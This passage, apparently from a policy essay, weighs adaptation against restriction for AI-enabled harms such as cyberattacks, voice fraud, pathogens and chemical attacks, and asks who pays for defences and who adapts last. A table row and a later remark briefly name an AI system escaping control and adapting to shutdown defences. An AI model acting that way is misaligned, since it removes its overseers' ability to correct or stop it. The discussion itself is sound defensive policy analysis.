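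A 3% miss rate is low for one order but less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − 0.97^k, which passes 50% at 23 attempts. Real attempts would not be independent, and a company should notice a customer whose orders keep triggering alarms. But an attacker could spread the attempts over many companies, so sellers have another reason to share information about suspicious customers.

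Screening also cannot help once someone has a working pathogen. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats it as one part of a system that also includes early detection of outbreaks, ways to trace an attack to its source, and medical response. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) also argues for layered defences, and says governments should build them now that scientists have shown AI can produce novel viruses, rather than wait for proof of a weapon.

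### Which harms leave time for defence

Adaptation works best when one defence stops many attacks and is cheap to copy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. All three are possible in software. A supplier can send a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, and an organisation with good backups can often recover from an attack that succeeds.

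| Harm | What can protect people after the capability spreads | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Patches, automatic updates, backups | Old equipment and slow installation |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Calling back on a known number, delays on large payments | People under pressure skip the check |
| A known pathogen | DNA screening, stockpiled vaccines and treatments | Sellers who do not screen; too few doses |
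| A new pathogen | Early detection, masks, faster vaccine development | People may die before a vaccine exists |
| A chemical attack | Controls on ingredients, protective equipment, antidotes | The harm can be over within minutes |
| An AI system that escapes control | Secure networks, plans for shutting systems down | The system may adapt to the defence |

Biological defences are slower because someone has to manufacture them and get them to people. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine nearly 11 months later. That is longer than the lag between closed and open models, and the outbreak had begun before anyone could start work on the vaccine. Masks and clean indoor air are more useful early on because they work against many airborne germs, including ones nobody has identified.

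Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments can strengthen the practical barriers to a biological attack, such as by tracking access to dangerous materials. But these barriers protect people less if AI also makes the laboratory work easier. Preventing a single successful attack matters much more for a pathogen that could kill millions than for most cyberattacks, so the case for restricting models is strongest for such pathogens. Toner also excludes loss of control over AI from the argument for adaptation, because people have long experience of criminals with new tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

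### Who pays, and who adapts last

Much of the money so far has come from AI companies and existing government budgets. The White House says Gold Eagle uses the agencies' current resources. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Credits help people find flaws, but the volunteers who maintain a lot of open-source software need time and money to fix them.

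The largest promise is the OpenAI Foundation's commitment of $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience" (Woollaston, 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*). But the foundation's original announcement, in October 2025, split the sum between medical research and AI resilience, so it is unclear how much will pay for defences.

Governments could spend more on security or make suppliers pay for it. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers to provide security updates for their products, generally for at least five years. In August 2026, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to find flaws and strengthen networks in state systems and critical infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect this work because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas an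 official can restrict an AI company with a single order.

Hospitals, schools and small public agencies are likely to adapt late, because they have few security staff and often cannot switch off old equipment to update it. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England and led hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, although Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited eight weeks earlier. Early access to a better model would not have helped these hospitals much, because they had not installed the patch they already had access to. Small firms have the same problem and often depend on a supplier to tell them they need an update.

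Poorer countries have less money to replace old systems, and early access to the strongest models has gone mainly to American organisations. These countries may also have to rely on help that arrives after an attack. In 2022 criminals crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry and later its public health system, and the president declared a national emergency. The following year, the United States offered $25 million for the country's cybersecurity. Medical defences have also spread unevenly. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received a Covid-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.
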